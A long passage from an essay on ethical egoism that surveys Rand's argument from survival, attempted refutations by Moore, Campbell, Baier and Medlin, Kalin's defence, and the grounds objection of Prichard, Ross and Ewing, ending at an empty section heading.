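Harry Binswanger, a defender of Rand, answered Nozick in a 1977 letter that Check Your Premises has since published. He argues that if Rand's indestructible robot gathered stones into piles and left footprints as it went, nothing would make the piles its goal and the footprints a side effect, because neither would make any difference to it. A heartbeat also has two effects, circulating the blood and making a noise, but we call circulation its function partly because it keeps the animal alive.

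This account is reasonable for hearts but less convincing for people, since we can usually tell their goals from what they intend. When a mother works nights to pay for her son's schooling, his education is her goal and her tiredness is a side effect, whether or not the schooling helps her survive. Binswanger would say that her wanting him to be educated can't show that his education is a value, because desires come from value judgments she has already made. But that claim about desires is part of Rand's theory, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts the theory.

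Step 3 also has problems. Animals of many species risk their lives to reproduce or to protect their young. Huemer notes that if an organism's ultimate value is whatever evolution has shaped it to pursue, its ultimate value would be copying its genes. Badhwar and Long add that the origin of a desire doesn't settle its proper goal. Sexual desire exists because of reproduction, but Rand would not have said that people should satisfy it only when they want children. Huemer also finds that the argument uses "value" to mean both what someone acts to gain and what is good for her. Rand admitted that people may act to gain things that are bad for them.

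Nozick asked what could make life itself valuable. One suggestion is that life is necessary for having any values, and whatever is necessary for a value is valuable. But that principle would make cancer valuable too, because nobody could value a cure for cancer if nobody ever got it. We could restrict the principle to things that are necessary for *all* values. Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), a blog post hostile to Nozick, reports his answer that, on Rand's own account, being mortal and being destructible are necessary for all values, so both would be valuable too.

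Binswanger replies that Rand never argued that life is valuable apart from anyone's choice. A person first chooses to live, and morality consists of what she must do given that choice, much as she must eat if she wants to survive. This avoids Nozick's puzzle but creates a serious problem. Badhwar and Long point out that a suicide bomber has not chosen to live, so it is hard to see how such a morality could condemn him for killing innocent people. Choosing to live also doesn't commit a person to living for her own sake. The mother on the night shift has chosen to live, partly in order to raise her son. Binswanger answers that there is no "spare time" in life, since any pursuit that doesn't support a person's life drains resources from it. That may be true, but the mother may still think her son's schooling is worth the resources it takes from her.

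Huemer considers step 5 the worst flaw, because it essentially *is* ethical egoism. Suppose Rand has shown that the only thing good for any person is that person's life. An altruist could accept this and conclude that he should promote everybody's life instead of their pleasure. Rand's defenders can say that value is always value *to* someone, so a neighbour's life is a value to the neighbour and not to the altruist. Huemer objects that Rand asserts this without arguing for it. In an essay printed in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Roderick Long, who is sympathetic to Rand, offers a way to get from facts to reasons. He argues that I can recognise that eating me may be good for a shark without approving of it, but once I see that something is good for an organism and that *I* am that organism, I can hardly remain neutral about it. This seems right, and it gives each person a reason to pursue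 her own good, but egoism also requires the claim that she has no other kind of reason.

### Parasites and the life proper to a human being

Step 4 is supposed to explain why an egoist shouldn't steal. Rand wrote that looters survive only because other people produce, and that they succeed only "for the range of a moment". She offered any criminal or dictatorship as evidence. Nozick replied that some people can live as parasites for their whole lives, even if not everyone can. Stalin and Mao both lived past seventy, and Badhwar and Long note that the two dictators' injustice endangered their subordinates far more than it endangered them.

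Rand could answer that she means survival "qua man", the survival of a rational being over a whole lifetime, rather than mere physical survival. Huemer accuses her of changing the meaning of "life" partway through the argument. The early steps concern plants and amoebas, so "life" there has to mean not being dead. If it means the life proper to a rational being, those steps are false of almost everything alive. She also gives no test for what is proper to a rational being. A successful thief would pass a test of survival, and the argument from life doesn't provide any other test.

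Binswanger explains "man's life" as a general standard for judging what will serve a person, not a second goal that replaces her own. It helps her in the way that knowledge of human health helps her judge her own health. People need principles because they can't foresee every consequence of what they do. This explanation makes sense of much of what Rand says, but it reduces honesty to an excellent rule of thumb, and the pension treasurer may have good evidence that his case is an exception.

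Objectivists, as Rand's followers are called, have another argument against the parasite, which Nozick called "formal". They argue that moral principles apply to everyone, so parasitism can't be a correct principle, because it works only if other people are not parasites. Nozick thought the argument was hard to fit into Rand's view. Binswanger thinks it fits if we limit it to fundamental principles. But the parasite can say that his fundamental principle is to do whatever best serves his own life, and that he is happy for everyone to follow it. The honest worker may be following the same principle in different circumstances.

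Rand also held that every human being is an end in himself, who should neither sacrifice himself to others nor sacrifice others to himself. Huemer asks what the first part means. If Smith's life is an end only for Smith, that gives Jones no reason not to use him. If it is an end absolutely, Jones ought to care about it for its own sake, and egoism is false. Rand's solution was that the interests of rational people never conflict, so Jones could gain nothing by sacrificing Smith. Long observes that nearly every major moral philosopher from Socrates to the medieval scholastics held the same view. But most of them thought that acting virtuously was itself part of a person's good, which the argument from survival doesn't show.

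### Agreement with ordinary judgments

Some egoists defend the theory in the way scientists defend a hypothesis, by its fit with the evidence:

1. A moral theory gains support from agreeing with the moral judgments we are most confident about.
2. Egoism agrees with many of these, such as the duties to keep promises and do one's share.
3. It agrees with some of them better than utilitarianism does.
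4. So we have reason to prefer egoism to utilitarianism.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shaver illustrates step 3 with a job. Suppose an unemployed stranger would benefit slightly more from your job than you do. If nobody else is affected, utilitarianism implies that you ought to give it to him, but most people think you may keep it. Egoism fits that judgment, as well as the judgment that people needn't let others exploit them.

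But most people think that you *may* keep the job, whereas ethical egoism implies that you *must* if keeping it is best for you. On that view, someone who gave up her post so that a needier colleague could stay would be acting wrongly, though most of us would call her generous. An egoist could allow such gifts by claiming only that people may always do what is best for them, but that is weaker than full ethical egoism. Common-sense morality permits both choices, so it does better here than either theory.

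Critics can also appeal to judgments that seem firmer than the one about the job, such as that the treasurer should not take the pensions. Huemer argues, more starkly, that if egoism is true, anyone who could gain a net benefit worth a dime by torturing and killing 500 people ought to do it.

Keith Burgess-Jackson, who finds egoism attractive, complains that critics treat such cases as fatal to egoism but treat similar ones as mere difficulties for utilitarianism. In one case against utilitarianism, described by H. J. McCloskey, the only way to stop deadly race riots in a town is to frame an innocent man, and utilitarianism seems to require framing him. Feldman's textbook has four chapters on utilitarianism, which leave readers to judge whether the objections succeed. Its one chapter on egoism ends with a section called "The Refutation of Egoism", based on the pension case. Rachels rejected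 egoism in 1974 for having a false implication, but in 1979 he dismissed the same style of objection to utilitarianism as question-begging.

Utilitarians have several standard replies, and Burgess-Jackson argues that egoists may use all of them:

- **Dismiss the example as fanciful.** A real treasurer would run a serious risk of arrest before he reached the island.
- **Dispute the facts.** The philosopher Tara Smith considers Bill, whose friend Alex has a wonderful job offer across the country. Egoism may seem to imply that Bill should talk him out of it. Smith answers that Alex would be frustrated and might discover the deception, and the friendship would suffer.
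- **Move to rules.** A rule egoist follows the general rules that would serve her best if she accepted them on every occasion. These probably include a rule against stealing.
- **Accept the implication.** The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart said that if his theory clashed with common moral opinion, so much the worse for common opinion.

The first two replies reduce the number of awkward cases, but they make the wrongness of the theft depend on the treasurer's chances of getting away with it. Rule egoism avoids this only if he has a reason to follow the rule when he can see that breaking it would benefit him. Burgess-Jackson says that rule utilitarians face the same problem. Accepting the implication is consistent, but an egoist who dismisses our horror at the treasurer can't also use the argument from ordinary judgments, which relies on our feeling that we may keep our jobs.

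Burgess-Jackson rightly says that Feldman applied a double standard, but admits that removing it would show only that the two theories stand or fall together. Even that may be too generous to egoism, because the frame-up in McCloskey's town would at least save lives, whereas the killings in Huemer's example gain somebody ten cents. Burgess-Jackson grants that people may find egoism the more repugnant of the two, but he denies that this is a reason to dismiss it.

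### Virtue as part of a person's good

The oldest form of egoism tries to remove such cases altogether. Long explains what it adds with the example of a lottery ticket. Working for a living is normally a better way to survive than searching the gutter for discarded tickets, but anyone who happens to see a winning ticket there has no reason to leave it. If honesty is only a strategy for survival, then a chance to cheat safely is like the winning ticket. Plato raised essentially this objection in the *Republic*. The ancient alternative runs:

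1. Each person ought to live the life that is best for her.
2. The best life for a human being consists largely in acting virtuously, and virtue includes justice and generosity.
3. So each person ought to act justly and generously.

Long thinks that Rand wavered between the two views, and that the ancient one predominates in her novels. Her architect hero Howard Roark refuses to cheat his clients because he would regard living off other people's work as incompatible with the independence he prizes, not because honesty might help him live longer. Badhwar's *Omitting Practical Wisdom* (Cato Unbound, 2010) similarly replies to Huemer that Rand's readers find in her an egoism closer to Aristotle's than to Hobbes's. On this reading, the treasurer is worse off for his theft even if he enjoys every day on the island.

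Many people, including Shaver, find that hard to believe. Defenders answer that happiness is more than contentment. Badhwar and Long describe it as emotional fulfilment in worthwhile goals, and many people have concluded from Nozick's experience machine that a life can go worse than it feels. But people on the machine are deceived about their lives, while the treasurer really has his yacht, so the example may not apply to him.

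The word "largely" in step 2 raises a further difficulty. Long claims that if virtue is an essential part of a person's good, she can never achieve that good by vicious means. The treasurer therefore cannot gain a complete good life by vice, but he may only want the better of two incomplete ones. If honesty would leave him poor and ill, the money might make up for the loss of virtue. To rule this out, the ancient egoist must claim that virtue outweighs everything else a person could gain, which is much stronger than claiming that virtue is good for her.

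The other standard objection is that the theory assumes the morality it should explain. The theft harms the treasurer's character only because it is unjust, and it is unjust because of what it does to the pensioners. A defender can reply that the pensioners' claims explain why the theft is unjust, while the treasurer's own good explains why he should care about being just. This position is coherent, but it abandons ethical egoism's claim that self-interest makes acts right or wrong, leaving rational egoism combined with a demanding view of welfare.

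Some defenders of ethical egoism think that modern philosophers have misunderstood what ethics is for. *Toward a truer understanding of ethical egoism*, a thesis, argues that the main question of ethics is how to live one's life, as the ancients supposed, and not how to deal with other people. Machan, in *The Ethics of Benign Selfishness*, draws on Aristotle and Socrates for an egoism that he calls "benign", but it still differs from common-sense morality because he considers self-sacrifice unethical except in very rare cases. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others would have to be one of those exceptions for his act to be ethical.

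## Whether ethical egoism contradicts itself or fails to count as a morality

A theory can be true even if nobody has found a good argument for it. Critics of egoism have therefore looked for a proof that it cannot be true, one that an egoist would have to accept whatever her intuitions about cases like the pension treasurer's. *Discrediting Egoism* (Sanford, 2021) compares such a proof to the Holy Grail and calls the search for it quixotic at best. Philosophers searched hardest in the 1960s and 1970s. Burgess-Jackson reports a consensus that every attempt to show egoism incoherent has failed. *On an Alleged Refutation of Ethical Egoism* (Tilley, 2023) agrees, but finds none of the published replies to the most challenging attempt satisfying.

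### Moore on "my own good"

The most famous attempt is also one of the weakest. G. E. Moore made it in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), against Sidgwick, who thought that an egoist could treat her happiness as the ultimate end for herself without claiming that it was good from any wider point of view. Moore thought that "for herself" added nothing but confusion. His argument runs roughly as follows:

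1. Egoism holds that each person's own good is the only thing she ought to aim at.
2. A person can possess a thing or a pleasure, but she can't possess its goodness.
3. So "my own good" can only mean that it is good, absolutely, that I should have a certain thing.
4. If it is good absolutely that I should have it, everyone else has as much reason to aim at my having it as I do.
5. So if my good is the only thing I ought to aim at, it is the only thing anybody ought to aim at.
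6. Egoism makes this claim about every person, so it implies that many different things are each the only good thing.

Moore called this "an absolute contradiction" and thought that nobody could want a more complete refutation.

The argument depends on steps 3 and 4. H. A. Prichard, an Oxford philosopher who rejected egoism for other reasons, replied that the egoist doesn't need the word "good". She can say that Anna ought to aim at Anna's happiness and Ben at Ben's, and these two claims don't conflict. Sidgwick had usually stated egoism this way.

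C. D. Broad replies by keeping the word "good" and denying step 4. An egoist can agree that relief from toothache is equally good whoever gets it, and still hold that each person should be concerned only with the good things in her own mind. Shaver (2022), in *The Decline of Egoism*, points out that many opponents of egoism also need to separate what is good from what a person should aim at. Deontologists think that some acts, such as breaking a promise for a slightly better result, are wrong even when they would produce the most good. Prichard thought that a man may owe more to his own father than to a stranger who would benefit more. Both views reject the assumption behind step 4, that goodness alone settles what everyone should aim at.

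Utilitarians can keep that assumption, and some of Moore's contemporaries did. Bertrand Russell compared the egoist to a man who on Sundays thinks only of his welfare on future Sundays, and on Mondays only of his welfare on future Mondays. The comparison suggests that favouring oneself is arbitrary, which is a serious charge, but a preference can be arbitrary without being contradictory.

Later philosophers, including J. L. Mackie in 1976, rejected step 3 instead. They treat "good for me" as a separate concept, not as a combination of "good" and "mine". What is good for Anna gives her a reason to pursue it but may give Ben none. Philosophers call such a reason agent-relative, because it holds for one person because of her relation to the thing. Moore had considered several possible meanings of "good for him", for instance that the thing will belong only to him, or that it is fitting for him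 to aim at it. But he explained each in terms of absolute goodness, so his list leaves out the concept his opponents wanted.

Gauthier's *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983) shows that agent-relative reasons can apply to everyone. Suppose burying nuclear waste in the Antarctic would give Gauthier a better chance of survival than burying it in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. On Moore's view, if that gives Gauthier a reason to choose the Antarctic, it gives everyone the same reason. On Gauthier's view, each person has a reason to choose whichever site improves her own chances. Both rules apply to everyone, but only Moore's gives everyone the same aim. Gauthier adds that if all reasons had to be shared by everyone, the standard theory of rational choice would fail along with egoism, because economists also assume that people can reasonably rank the same outcomes differently.

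### Two people and one seat

Other critics look for the contradiction in the actions egoism recommends. In an example Shaver gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anna and Ben would each benefit from going to a hockey game, but only one seat is left. Egoism apparently recommends that each of them go, but they can't both go.

The egoist can reply that she never recommended that *both* go. Egoism ranks outcomes by how good they are for Anna when Anna is choosing, and for Ben when Ben is choosing. It has no further ranking that includes the impossible outcome in which both sit in the seat. Its advice to each is to try for the seat, as a coach might advise two runners to try to win the same race. If Ben gets there first, Anna can no longer go to the game, so she does nothing wrong by watching it at home. Although she is disappointed, both have done what egoism requires.

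Lecture notes from Lander University list a related objection, that egoism implies the same act is both right and wrong. For example, Ben's taking the seat is good for Ben and bad for Anna. But for an ethical egoist, only Ben's interests determine whether his act is right, so Anna's loss is not a reason against it.

Gauthier describes a harder case in which Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away, while Brian wants to go only if Jane is there.

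| Who goes | Who could have done better |
|---|---|
| Both | Jane, by staying home |
| Neither | Jane, by going |
| Only Jane | Brian, by going too |
| Only Brian | Brian, by staying home |

In the hockey case, both people could do what was best for them given what the other did, but here no pair of choices allows that. Saying that each should do what is best given what she expects the other to do doesn't help much. If Jane knows that Brian is an egoist, she can expect him to stay home only if she thinks he wrongly expects her to stay home. One of them always has to assume that the other is mistaken.

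A result by the mathematician John Nash partly answers this objection. In 1951 he proved that any situation with finitely many people and options has at least one equilibrium, in which no one can do better by changing only their own choice, provided that people may leave their choices to chance. Suppose Brian values the party at 1 if both go, ½ if neither goes, 1/10 if he goes alone and 0 if only Jane goes. If Jane uses a random device that sends her with probability 2/7, Brian can expect 5/14 whether he goes or stays home, so he gains nothing by switching. On similar assumptions about Jane's preferences, Brian should go with probability 3/5, so that Jane gains nothing by switching either.

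One of them will still regret the result when they find out who went. Other situations have several equilibria, as when friends want to meet and don't care where. Gauthier doesn't think it's obvious how egoists would settle on one. He gives the charge of inconsistency the Scottish verdict of "not proven".

That may be slightly too cautious, at least if the charge is contradiction. Egoism does have a difficulty here that utilitarianism lacks, because Jane and Brian can't both meet its standard. If they both aimed at the highest total welfare, some pair of choices would produce it, and neither could then improve on the result alone. But this difficulty doesn't make egoism contradictory. In every row of the table, it implies that one of them chose rightly and the other wrongly, and it never implies that the same act was both right and wrong.

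### Campbell's refutation

Richmond Campbell's *A Short Refutation of Ethical Egoism* (1972) is the attempt that Tilley considers the most challenging. It starts from competition, like the hockey case, but adds a principle about duty:

1. There can be a situation in which doing a certain act is best for one person, M, and preventing M from doing it is best for another person, N.
2. If ethical egoism is true, M morally ought to do the act in that situation and N morally ought to prevent M from doing it.
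3. If M morally ought to do the act and N morally ought to prevent it, then it is logically possible that M does the act and N prevents M from doing it.
4. That is not logically possible.
5. So ethical egoism is false.

Steps 1 and 4 are hard to deny, and step 2 follows from the definition of ethical egoism. Campbell thought it was self-evident that if two people each ought to do something in a situation, it can't be logically impossible for them to do both things, and that step 3 followed from this principle. The principle resembles "ought implies can" but is stronger, because it requires that the two acts be possible *together*, not just that M be able to do her act and N be able to do his.

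Jan Österberg challenged the principle in 1988 with an example about a road accident. Two drivers reach an injured man who will die unless one of them takes him to hospital quickly. The better driver, who has the faster car, ought to take him but refuses, so the other driver ought to take him. Each of them ought to drive the man, but they can't both do it. Tilley doesn't think this refutes step 3, which is about prevention, because the better driver chose not to help and wasn't prevented by the other. Tilley also thinks the example needs more detail before every plausible moral theory would agree on the drivers' duties.

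In a simplified version of Tilley's example, Mel is about to climb a mountain. If he reaches the peak, his proud mother will give two million dollars to worthy charities. His father, who worries about his safety, will give thirty million to worthy charities if Nell stops the climb, which she could easily do by removing some equipment from Mel's backpack. Mel knows that Nell won't do this.

If Mel climbs, the charities get two million dollars. If he stays home, they get nothing, because his father pays only if Nell stops him. So he ought to climb. If Nell lets him climb, the charities get two million, and if she stops him, they get thirty million. So she ought to stop him. Each of them can do what he or she ought to do, but they cannot both do it, because Mel cannot reach the peak if Nell stops him. Step 3 is therefore false.

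One might object that Nell can't have a duty to stop Mel from doing his duty. Kurt Baier and William Baumer both used such a principle against egoism. Tilley allows that interfering with someone's duty may count against an act, as theft does, but in this case so much good depends on Nell's interference that it outweighs both. Mel's duty also depends on what Nell will do. If she were going to take his equipment, he could not make the climb and so would have no duty to make it.

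Tilley doubts that anyone can repair step 3. A critic might restrict it to cases in which both people try equally hard to do their duty. But we can suppose that both make a modest effort, which is enough for Mel to succeed, while Nell would have to try hard to stop him. Österberg considered restricting the step to duties that each person has whatever the other does, but found that this requires changes elsewhere that damage the argument. This is to be expected, since what is best for an egoist usually depends on what other people do.

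Nearly all the benefit in Tilley's example goes to strangers, so a utilitarian would reach the same verdicts about Mel and Nell as an egoist. If we replace "best for" in step 1 with "produces the most total welfare", and make the matching change in step 2, Campbell's argument becomes a refutation of act utilitarianism, the standard form of the theory. A further variation would refute W. D. Ross's theory, in which people weigh several basic duties against one another. Tilley finds it very hard to believe that one short argument refutes so many theories. A critic of utilitarianism might welcome that result, but she would still have to explain what Mel or Nell ought to do instead.

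### Whether a consistent egoism is a morality

Some critics accept that egoism is consistent but deny that it is a moral theory. Egoism meets the formal requirements because it prescribes actions, and prescribes the same ones for people in relevantly similar situations. The disputed requirements concern the purpose of morality.

Baier held that morality exists to settle conflicts of interest from a standpoint that favours neither side. In *The Moral Point of View* (1958) he imagined two candidates for the presidency of a country, each of whom would gain from the other's death. Egoism seems to imply that each ought to kill the other and foil the other's attempt. Each would then know what to do, but their conflict would remain unresolved.

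Egoists can answer that fighting is usually a bad way to serve one's own interests. Moseley considers two people in a wilderness who find the only source of drinking water at the same time, and argues that they would gain more by sharing it and guarding it together than by fighting. This answer works when the two need each other, but less well in another of Moseley's cases, where a young man would inherit millions by murdering his rich uncle. Moseley suggests that the egoist might appeal to the uncle's rights, but admits that rights are difficult to derive from each person's pursuit of her own good.

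A more direct answer is that a moral theory needn't settle every conflict. Most people think parents should put their own children first, so if two sick children need the last dose of a medicine, common-sense morality tells each child's parent to try to get it. But it also forbids either parent to kill the other for the dose, and it would allow them to draw lots. Egoism can recommend such limits only while they serve each parent's interests, so Baier's objection is strongest when one side is clearly stronger or can act in secret.

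Brian Medlin argued in 1957 that an egoist usually violates her own principles by teaching them. If she persuades her neighbours to seek only their own advantage, she makes them more dangerous to her. She may enjoy preaching enough to make up for the harm, but Medlin thought little of a doctrine that people could promote only in special circumstances. Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"* (2013) quotes the objection at length.

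Medlin also argued that the egoist's attitudes are inconsistent. He believed that ultimate moral principles state no facts and that people use them to express their attitudes and induce similar ones in others. On this view, someone who urges egoism on Tom, Dick and Harry expresses a wish for Tom to come out on top, whatever happens to the other two, and the same wish for Dick and for Harry. These wishes conflict, so they can't guide anyone. John Hospers replied in 1961 that the egoist could hope instead that each of them *tries* to come out on top, like a spectator who wants a good contest. This removes the inconsistency, though only an egoist who enjoys danger would want to live among such competitors. An egoist can also reject Medlin's view of moral language. If "everyone ought to serve herself" states a truth, she can believe it without wanting everyone to act on it.

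Even so, an egoist will find it hard to use her theory as people ordinarily use a morality. Shaver notes that she is unlikely to blame others for breaking its rules, to justify herself to them by appealing to it, or to express resentment or forgiveness. Suppose Anna is an egoist and Ben got the last seat by lying to her. If the lie was best for Ben, Anna has to agree that he acted rightly. She can take revenge, but she can't sincerely complain that he wronged her. Nor could a retired worker who was an egoist sincerely complain that the treasurer who took his pension wronged him, if taking it was best for the treasurer.

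Secrecy alone doesn't disqualify a moral theory. Sidgwick thought that utilitarians might sometimes do more good by keeping their reasoning private, and few people conclude for that reason that utilitarianism is not a morality. But a utilitarian who learned that a theft had made things worse overall could say that the thief acted wrongly because of what he did to his victims. Under egoism, harm to the victims does not in itself make the theft wrong, so they cannot object to it on that ground.

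Another proposed test is that a moral theory must sometimes require a sacrifice that is never repaid. Ethical egoism by definition never does. But the test excludes too much, since someone who believes that God repays every sacrifice plainly has a morality. We could ask instead whether a duty would remain if the repayment stopped. The believer can say that it would, but the egoist cannot. Many people will think that duty differs from prudence because it remains even without repayment. An egoist can reply that the critic has defined morality so as to exclude egoism.

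### Kalin's defence and the retreat to reasons

In papers from the 1970s, Jesse Kalin gave egoism a form that avoids most of these charges. He defined it as the view that a person ought, all things considered, to do an act if and only if it is in her overall interest. He meant that each person is rationally justified in acting that way, not that it would be good or desirable for everyone to do so. Such an egoist applies her principle to everybody without wanting everybody to follow it. Shaver makes a similar point about games, where a player can think her opponent would be wise to adopt a strategy while hoping that he won't.

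*Egoism and the Structure of Practical Reasoning* (1985), a doctoral dissertation, calls Kalin's defence of egoism the best up to that time, but argues that egoistic reasoning is not objective by Kalin's own criteria. The argument draws on Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Gauthier groups Nagel with Moore among those who think that a reason for one person must be a reason for everyone. An egoist who has rejected that assumption in Moore's argument will probably reject it in this one too.

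As Tilley points out, Kalin's definition concerns what people ought to do all things considered, not what they *morally* ought to do, so it no longer competes with utilitarianism as an account of moral duty. This is in effect the move to rational egoism that Shaver recommends, and it means the egoist need not argue about what counts as a moral theory. Rational egoism has its own difficulties, and it is also vulnerable to Prichard's objection that a drowning man's need is itself a reason to save him.

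An egoist who makes this move also gives up the claim to ground morality. A rational egoist can agree that the treasurer's act is wrong because of what it does to the pensioners. She adds only that he has most reason to do it anyway.

An egoist may not be able to get from rational egoism to ethical egoism by adding the premise that the best moral theory must identify what each person has most reason to do. Critics say that any morality must also sometimes require uncompensated sacrifice. If they are right, and people never have most reason to make such a sacrifice, then no theory can meet both conditions and there is no correct morality. To reach ethical egoism, the egoist would have to show that morality never requires uncompensated sacrifice, which is the argument she turned to rational egoism to avoid.

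## Whether self-interest is the only reason and whether favouring oneself is arbitrary

Nearly everyone agrees that a person has a reason to do what benefits her. An egoist who gives up talk of moral duty and speaks only of reasons still has to defend the further claim that nothing else ever gives a person a reason, except as a means to that benefit. Some critics think this claim is plainly false. Others think it is arbitrary, because it treats each person's own welfare as the only welfare that matters in itself to her decisions.

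### How egoism went out of fashion

Sidgwick died in 1900 without finding a way to refute egoism, and on some readings T. H. Green, the other leading moral philosopher of late-Victorian Britain, was sympathetic to it. In 1939 W. D. Ross wrote that the view that we should seek only our own pleasure had been out of date for a generation. Several surveys of ethics from the 1950s and 1960s don't mention egoism.

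Shaver thinks the best explanation is an argument that Prichard made central and that Ross, E. F. Carritt and A. C. Ewing took up. Shaver calls it the grounds objection because it concerns the grounds of right action, the facts that make acts right.

Its influence is hard to prove, since few later writers explained why they had stopped discussing egoism. Shaver allows that other things may have contributed to egoism's decline. Fewer people believed that God would repay their sacrifices after death, which made the conflict between egoism and ordinary morality more obvious, and the First World War may have made egoism unpopular. But the objection is worth examining even if it persuaded fewer people than Shaver suspects.

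### The grounds objection

The objection makes two claims:

- There are reasons to act other than one's own benefit. For example, the fact that an act would help someone, or would keep a promise, is a reason to do it.
- What makes an act right is sometimes a fact of this kind, and not the act's benefit to the person who does it.

Anyone who accepts the claim about rightness must also accept the claim about reasons, since a fact can't make an act right without counting in its favour. But someone could accept the claim about reasons alone. She might think that a promise always gives her some reason to keep it but that self-interest always outweighs that reason, in which case she would reach the same verdicts as an egoist without being one.

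Prichard came to the objection by asking what people want from moral philosophy. At some point a thoughtful person finds her duties irksome, notices what she gives up for them, and wonders whether she has to carry them out. Philosophers since Plato have tried to show her that she will be happier if she does. Prichard's *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912) argues that this answer can only make her *want* to keep her promises, not convince her that she *ought* to. He later compared this to getting up early. Thinking of what she would gain may make her less reluctant to leave a warm bed, but it won't make her think that she has a duty to.

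Shaver finds this version weak because it assumes the egoist appeals to what a person wants. An egoist can say that someone ought to get up because it is good for her, whether she wants to or not. This "ought" is as unconditional as any other.

A better argument comes from Prichard's 1928 essay "Duty and Interest", reprinted in *Moral writings* (2002). If benefiting yourself is what makes an act a duty, then it is your only duty, and Prichard thought that nobody really believes this. When people think they ought to do something, they have some other fact in mind, such as that they promised to do it or that their parents need looking after. In his view, an act is right because of the change it brings about together with the relation between the person acting and the people affected. In the canal example, the change is that a stranger lives, and the relation is only that both are human beings.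 Prichard thought that people who know such facts recognise the duty directly, much as they see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. Thomas Hurka's *Prichard on Moral Obligation* (2010) connects this with Prichard's belief that moral truths can't be derived from truths of any other kind.

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) wrote that egoism "comes to grief" because a great part of duty consists in respecting other people's rights and furthering their interests, whatever the consequences for ourselves. He listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning kindnesses and not injuring others. He called these duties "prima facie" because each is binding unless a weightier one conflicts with it. His list also includes improving one's own character and mind, so he thought a person's own good was relevant to her duty. He was much less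 sure that anyone has a duty to give herself pleasure.

Ewing stated the objection most clearly. He granted that if an act adds to your own happiness, that is a good reason of some sort for doing it. But he argued that even if hurting other people never benefited you, that would not be the main reason it is wrong. Hurting someone needlessly and on purpose is enough to make an act wrong. Ewing also explained that egoism attracts philosophers because they would like to bring all of ethics under a single principle. Once they have found one consideration that obviously gives people reasons, they are tempted to derive every other reason from it.

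### Why it makes no difference if morality pays

Egoists have worked hard to show that decent behaviour is good for the person who behaves decently. Ross granted that Plato may have been right about this, but thought it "irrelevant to the rightness of the act".

Suppose Anna has promised to drive Ben to a hospital appointment on Saturday. An egoist can agree with common sense that she should drive him, because Ben will return the favour and her friends will go on trusting her. But for the egoist, the promise matters only because of what breaking it would do to her. Most people think it counts for something even without those consequences. Other duties can still outweigh it. Ross thought he could break a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident, because the duty to relieve distress would then be stronger.

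Suppose a child is drowning and her parents will pay a large reward to whoever pulls her out. The reward gives a passer-by a reason to rescue her, so egoism requires the rescue. But an egoist also has to say that the child's imminent death does not, by itself, give the passer-by any reason to act. Unlike the woman at the canal, this passer-by has plenty to gain, yet the egoist's explanation seems to leave out the most important fact, which is that the child will otherwise die.

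Ewing also argued that egoism sometimes gives the wrong verdict. He imagined a dying person who would get the most happiness from taking revenge. Egoists usually have reason to hold back because they could face retaliation, a bad reputation or years of guilt, but this person will die before any of these take effect. Egoism would therefore require the revenge, not just permit it. Ewing thought egoism could justify some of the worst acts ever done.

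An egoist might reply that revenge always leaves people feeling hollow, so no dying person would enjoy it as much as making peace. Egoism would then imply that the revenge is wrong, but only because it would spoil the avenger's last hours. What happened to the victim would still not matter in itself. The grounds objection therefore applies even when the egoist reaches the right verdict, which is why Prichard saw no need to examine each attempt to show that acting morally is in one's interest. Ross had a further reason to argue about grounds. He thought we are more certain of general principles, such as that a promise counts for something, than of our duty in any particular case.

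Ewing applied the objection to egoists who include virtue in a person's own good. He asked whether a man who decided everything by its effects on his own character would be a prig rather than a saint. Defenders of Aristotle reply that a virtuous person helps her friend for the friend's sake. Shaver doubts this is enough, because the theory still seems to recommend helping on the ground that it benefits the helper. The virtuous person could instead have two separate reasons that always coincide, one from her own good and one from her friend's. That would answer the objection, but her own good would then not be her only reason.

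### Replies to the grounds objection

An egoist can say that the objection begs the question, since it starts from the belief that she is wrong. Shaver replies that whether it does depends on what she is trying to do. Many egoists wanted to vindicate ordinary morality by showing that it serves our interests. But ordinary morality includes beliefs about *why* we ought to keep promises and save children, so an egoist who replaces those beliefs hasn't vindicated it.

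A more radical egoist can say that the beliefs are false, but she then needs an argument that nearly everyone is mistaken in thinking that a child's drowning is a reason to pull the child out. Egoists historically relied on psychological egoism, which the evidence counts against. They might instead trace the belief to religion, emotion or evolution, as Peter Singer and others have done with beliefs that conflict with utilitarianism. Shaver suspects that Prichard and his allies would have been more confident of the belief than of the premises of any such explanation, but concedes that this depends on the explanation. Neither Ross nor Ewing claimed to have a proof. Ross said he could only ask doubters to reflect again. Ewing said he could answer the arguments of someone who doubted every ordinary moral judgment, but could not refute that person.

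Another reply is that the objection depends on a specially moral "ought". Hurka's *Common Themes* (2014) explains that philosophers of this school took every genuine "ought" to be unconditional and, following Kant, took every unconditional "ought" to be moral, so they had no separate "ought" for prudence. A rational egoist can say they showed at most that self-interest isn't a *moral* reason, and she never claimed it was. This is a good answer to Prichard's stronger statements, in which self-interest is irrelevant to what we ought to do, because the reward for saving the child surely is a reason to save her. But the reply doesn't answer Ewing, who admits that reason and adds another, the child's need. That need counts in favour of saving her in the same broad sense as the reward does. An ethical egoist also can't use this reply, because her theory is about moral duty.

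The egoist might also say that the objection proves too much. Prichard, Ross and Carritt used a similar argument against ideal utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good, where knowledge and virtue count as good along with pleasure. Someone who keeps a promise is usually thinking of neither the total good nor her own. Yet the argument did far less to discredit ideal utilitarianism than to discredit egoism.

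Shaver explains that utilitarians have more to say in response. An ideal utilitarian can hold that breaking a promise is bad in itself, which comes close to the ordinary reason for keeping one. Utilitarians who care only about welfare can't say this, but they can say that promises do a great deal of good for people in general, which is a more believable basis for the duty than the good done to the person who made the promise. Utilitarians hardly need a reply about the drowning child, because their reason for pulling her out is that she will otherwise die, and most people would give the same reason. The objection therefore gives welfare utilitarians some trouble over promises, but it counts against egoism in both cases.

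### Hills on disagreement

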